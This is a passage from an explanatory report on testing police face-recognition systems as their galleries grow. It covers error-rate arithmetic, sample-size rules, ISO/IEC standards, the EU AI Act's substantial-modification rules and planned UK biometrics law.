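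Suppose the mated searches show that the stricter threshold raises the share of missed matches from 2% to 6%. To convert these rates into numbers of people, the agency needs its search volume, which is 60,000 a year (48,000 searches for men and 12,000 for women). Half of the people it searches for are in the current gallery, and 80% would be in the enlarged one.

| Per year | Current gallery | Enlarged, old threshold | Enlarged, new threshold |
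|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers reported as matches | 480 | 4,800 | 255 |
| Searches that miss an enrolled person | 600 | 960 | 2,880 |
| Searches that find the right person | 29,400 | 47,040 | 45,120 |

The first row counts strangers in all searches, including those reported alongside the right person, because a reviewer could pick the wrong one. If reviewers accepted a tenth of these strangers as matches, police would investigate about 25 innocent people a year at the new threshold. The evaluation needs to measure that share separately, because a larger gallery and a higher threshold leave reviewers with closer lookalikes.

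With the new threshold, the expansion looks good on every row except missed matches, but it loses 1,200 matches that police would have had without it. The 30,000 searches for people already in the custody gallery used to find the right person 29,400 times and now do so 28,200 times. The 16,920 matches with newly added people hide this loss. The agency could recover the lost matches by first searching the custody photographs separately at the old threshold, but that search would also return the 480 strangers again.

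The table also doesn't show who bears the risk. About 4.5 million women who had no photograph in the gallery could now be falsely matched, although the risk for each of them is small.

### Deciding in advance when to test again

Before it adds the photographs, the agency should decide what will trigger its next test. Once it has added them, it will have an interest in finding that the latest growth was too small to matter.

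In the example, the FPIR for women is exactly at the limit, so enrolling any more women would push it over. If the agency instead set the threshold for an FPIR of 0.5%, the number of enrolled women could double before the rate reached 1%, but the system would miss some additional matches. The agency could then require a new test once any group's entries had grown by 50% since the last test. Counting from the last test, not the last addition, means that a series of small expansions would also trigger a new test once they added up to 50%.

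An evaluation should be redone when the software is updated, the probes come from a new source or police change whom they search for, as well as when the population grows, because any of these changes can make the old results unreliable.

Monitoring can also show when an evaluation needs to be redone. In the example, about 75% of searches are expected to return somebody at the new threshold. If the share rose to 85%, police might be searching for more people who are enrolled, or false positives might have increased. Police couldn't tell which from the share alone, but either change would mean that the assumptions behind the test no longer held.

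### How many searches a low error rate needs

A test with no false positives doesn't prove that the FPIR is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent searches is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

If a test of n independent searches produces no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of 3. With no errors in 300 searches, the rate is probably no higher than 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 searches without an error.

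If the agency requires a test without errors, it may reject an acceptable system. A system with a true FPIR of 0.8% meets the agency's policy but has only a 9% chance of completing 300 searches without a false positive. The agency therefore needs a test large enough to measure the rate. By the rule of 30, also in the standard, a tester who sees at least 30 errors can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. At an FPIR of 1%, that takes about 3,000 searches. Narrowing the range to within 10% takes 260 errors, or about 26,000 searches.

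These numbers apply to each group separately. An agency that wanted figures for every combination of two sexes, four ethnic groups and three age bands would have 24 groups and need about 72,000 non-mated searches.

The limit also applies only to the gallery tested. If the FPIR grows in proportion to the number of entries, 3,000 error-free searches of a million entries give a limit of about 0.1% for that gallery, but about 1% for a gallery of ten million.

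Testers rarely have 3,000 volunteers, so they often use several photographs of each volunteer. Suppose they run 3,000 searches with ten photographs of each of 300 women. In the extreme case, either all of a woman's photographs resemble a stranger in the gallery or none do. Nine of each woman's ten photographs then add no information, and finding no errors supports an upper limit of 1% on the error rate instead of 0.1%.

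Real results lie between these extremes. A common approximation from survey statistics gives the number of independent searches as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of searches, m is the number of photographs per person and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person. With ten photographs each and a correlation of 0.3, 3,000 searches are worth about 811 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 0.4%.

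ISO/IEC consider the number of people more important than the number of searches, but note that bringing volunteers back for more photographs costs much less than finding new ones. For the same money, several searches per person often give a more precise result than one search each for slightly more people.

Testers can estimate the remaining uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws people at random from the test, along with their photographs, and recalculates the error rate. The standard recommends at least 1,000 draws for a 95% range. The bootstrap does not work if the test produced no errors, because every draw will also have none. A larger test cannot correct a biased choice of volunteers. If all 3,000 people were under 30, the agency would have a precise error rate for people under 30 rather than for the whole population.

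### The same steps for documents and users

A corpus or a user base has no simple equivalent of a non-mated face search, but each step has a replacement.

| Step in a face search | Corpus of documents | User base |
|---|---|---|
| Record size and composition | Count documents by subject, language, date and source | Count users by country, language and length of history |
| Test at several sizes | Rerun the old questions as documents join the corpus | Retrain the model as groups of new users join |
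| Run non-mated searches by group | Ask questions with no answer in the corpus, by subject and language | Measure results by group, with new users apart from old |
| Include the planned lookalikes | Add near-duplicate distractors, such as outdated editions | Include newcomers whose tastes conflict with those of existing users |
| Reset the threshold and report losses | Adjust when the system declines, and report right answers lost | Adjust the weight of each group, and report which groups lose |
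| Count people affected per year | Multiply error rates by the number of questions of each kind | Multiply each group's error rate by its number of users |
| Set a trigger | A new language, jurisdiction or type of document | A new country, or a set rise in any group's share |

Average accuracy can rise merely because users start asking about the new documents, so the evaluation should rerun the old questions. If accuracy on those questions falls, that suggests the larger corpus is the cause. The evaluator has to check the answer key first. If the company has also added this year's leave policy, last year's correct answer may now be wrong.

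The questions that had no answer in the old corpus need the same check, since a new document may answer some of them. The rest test whether the system still declines to answer when the corpus contains more passages that look relevant. If it gives no unsupported answers to 300 such questions, the rule of 3 puts an upper limit of 1% on its rate of unsupported answers. Thirty questions in ten wordings each would support a much weaker claim, just as ten photographs of each volunteer do.

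Testers should collect distractors from the documents the operator plans to add, because random web pages would make the test too easy.

For a recommender, the tester can follow Liu and colleagues and measure how adding new users changes accuracy for the earlier ones. A chatbot that does not learn from its users doesn't need this comparison, but its operator has to test it for each new group in that group's own languages, then multiply each group's error rate by its expected number of users.

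Such a test can establish less when a group is small. If a group has 500 members and none of them suffers a harmful error in the first month, the monthly rate of harmful errors could still be as high as 0.6%.

### What the testing standards require

ISO/IEC's 2021 standard covers much of the procedure. Testers who predict the performance of a system larger than the one they tested have to report both the number of entries and the model behind the prediction. Those who search galleries of several sizes should plot missed matches against gallery size. If they hold the false positive identification rate (FPIR) constant, they have to adjust the threshold at each size. The standard also advises against single summary figures such as the equal error rate.

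These rules apply once somebody has decided to run a test. The standard sets no amount of growth after which an operator must test again.

ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024) adds rules for comparing groups. Before the test, testers have to write down which groups and error rates they will compare, how large a difference they want to detect and how many people they need to test. They should not infer a person's group from the face image, because a distorted photograph could affect both the group label and the match.

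The tester also has to report any difference between the test and the conditions of use. A balanced test gallery, like the one the UK laboratory used for the police database, would be one. The standard leaves regulators and buyers to set the acceptable gap between groups. Its requirements cover the conditions planned at the time of the test, so they would not by themselves require an operator to test again when the population's composition changes.

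The 2025 ISO/IEC standard comes closest to dealing with growth. It covers systems that identify people who did not deliberately present themselves, such as passers-by on camera. ISO/IEC would prefer every similarity score to correspond to an expected false positive identification rate (FPIR), and to keep doing so as the database grows. In their example, a score of 10 corresponds to an FPIR of 1%, 20 to 0.1% and 30 to 0.01%. If the FPIR grew in proportion to the database, the software would have to lower every score by 10 after a tenfold expansion.

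An operator could then keep its threshold at 20 and still get an FPIR of 0.1%. This is only a preference, and a test would have to show that the software's correction worked for each group. The correction would also make the software miss some true matches, as happens with other scores that adjust to the gallery.

The two older standards may change. In 2025, ISO/IEC marked the 2024 standard for revision, and in September of that year it did the same with the 2021 standard. A revision could add a rule on when to repeat a test.

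### Whether EU law would require a new assessment

The EU AI Act treats remote biometric identification as high-risk, so a provider has to assess whether a system conforms to the Act before putting it on the market. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. *Substantial Modification (EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide, describes this as a change that is made after the system reaches the market and affects the conformity assessment or the intended purpose. Its examples include retraining on new data and extending a system from German-speaking countries to the whole EU. The Act's definition excludes changes that the provider foresaw and planned for in the original assessment, unless they alter the intended purpose.

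The definition does not mention database size. Routine additions would probably not count, because every police gallery changes daily and a provider can plan for that. There is a stronger case for counting the expansion in the example. At the old threshold, it would raise the FPIR for women from 0.8% to 17%, which could affect compliance with the Act's accuracy requirements. It would also extend the search from people police had taken into custody to most adults, which arguably changes the purpose. A provider that had tested with ten million entries from the start could argue that it had planned for this size.

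Whether enlarging a gallery counts as a substantial modification also affects who is responsible. According to *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy), a police force that substantially modifies a system may take on the provider's duties. If enlarging a gallery counted, a force that merged two databases could have to carry out an assessment that the vendor previously handled.

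Guidelines on substantial modification may settle the question. The EU's AI Office was drafting them in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the draft guidelines the European Commission published in May cover only which systems are high-risk.

Under a political agreement between EU lawmakers, the duties are expected to apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery (Jones Day, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). A police face search would normally be a stand-alone system.

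### The UK's planned law

On 4 November 2026, the UK government announced plans for a new law on the use of biometrics by police and other public bodies. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the law will set out these bodies' powers and obligations and create an independent oversight body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. The Home Office says that in extreme cases the oversight body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

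The summary promises a legal code of practice for police and rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. It does not mention the size or composition of the database, so a test like NPL's, on a small balanced gallery, could satisfy the testing promise as worded.

The gap matters because the searchable population may grow. According to the Home Office's *Options assessment*, the consultation before the plans included the question of when police access to images on other government databases might be justified. Adding passport or driving licence photographs would change both the size and the composition of the set of images police search, much as in the invented example.

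The government still has to write the code of practice, in consultation with the new regulator. The code could require police to publish the size and composition of the gallery used in each test, and to test again before searching a much larger or different one. A general duty to test for bias would not achieve this, because a force could meet it once and then enlarge the gallery without testing again.
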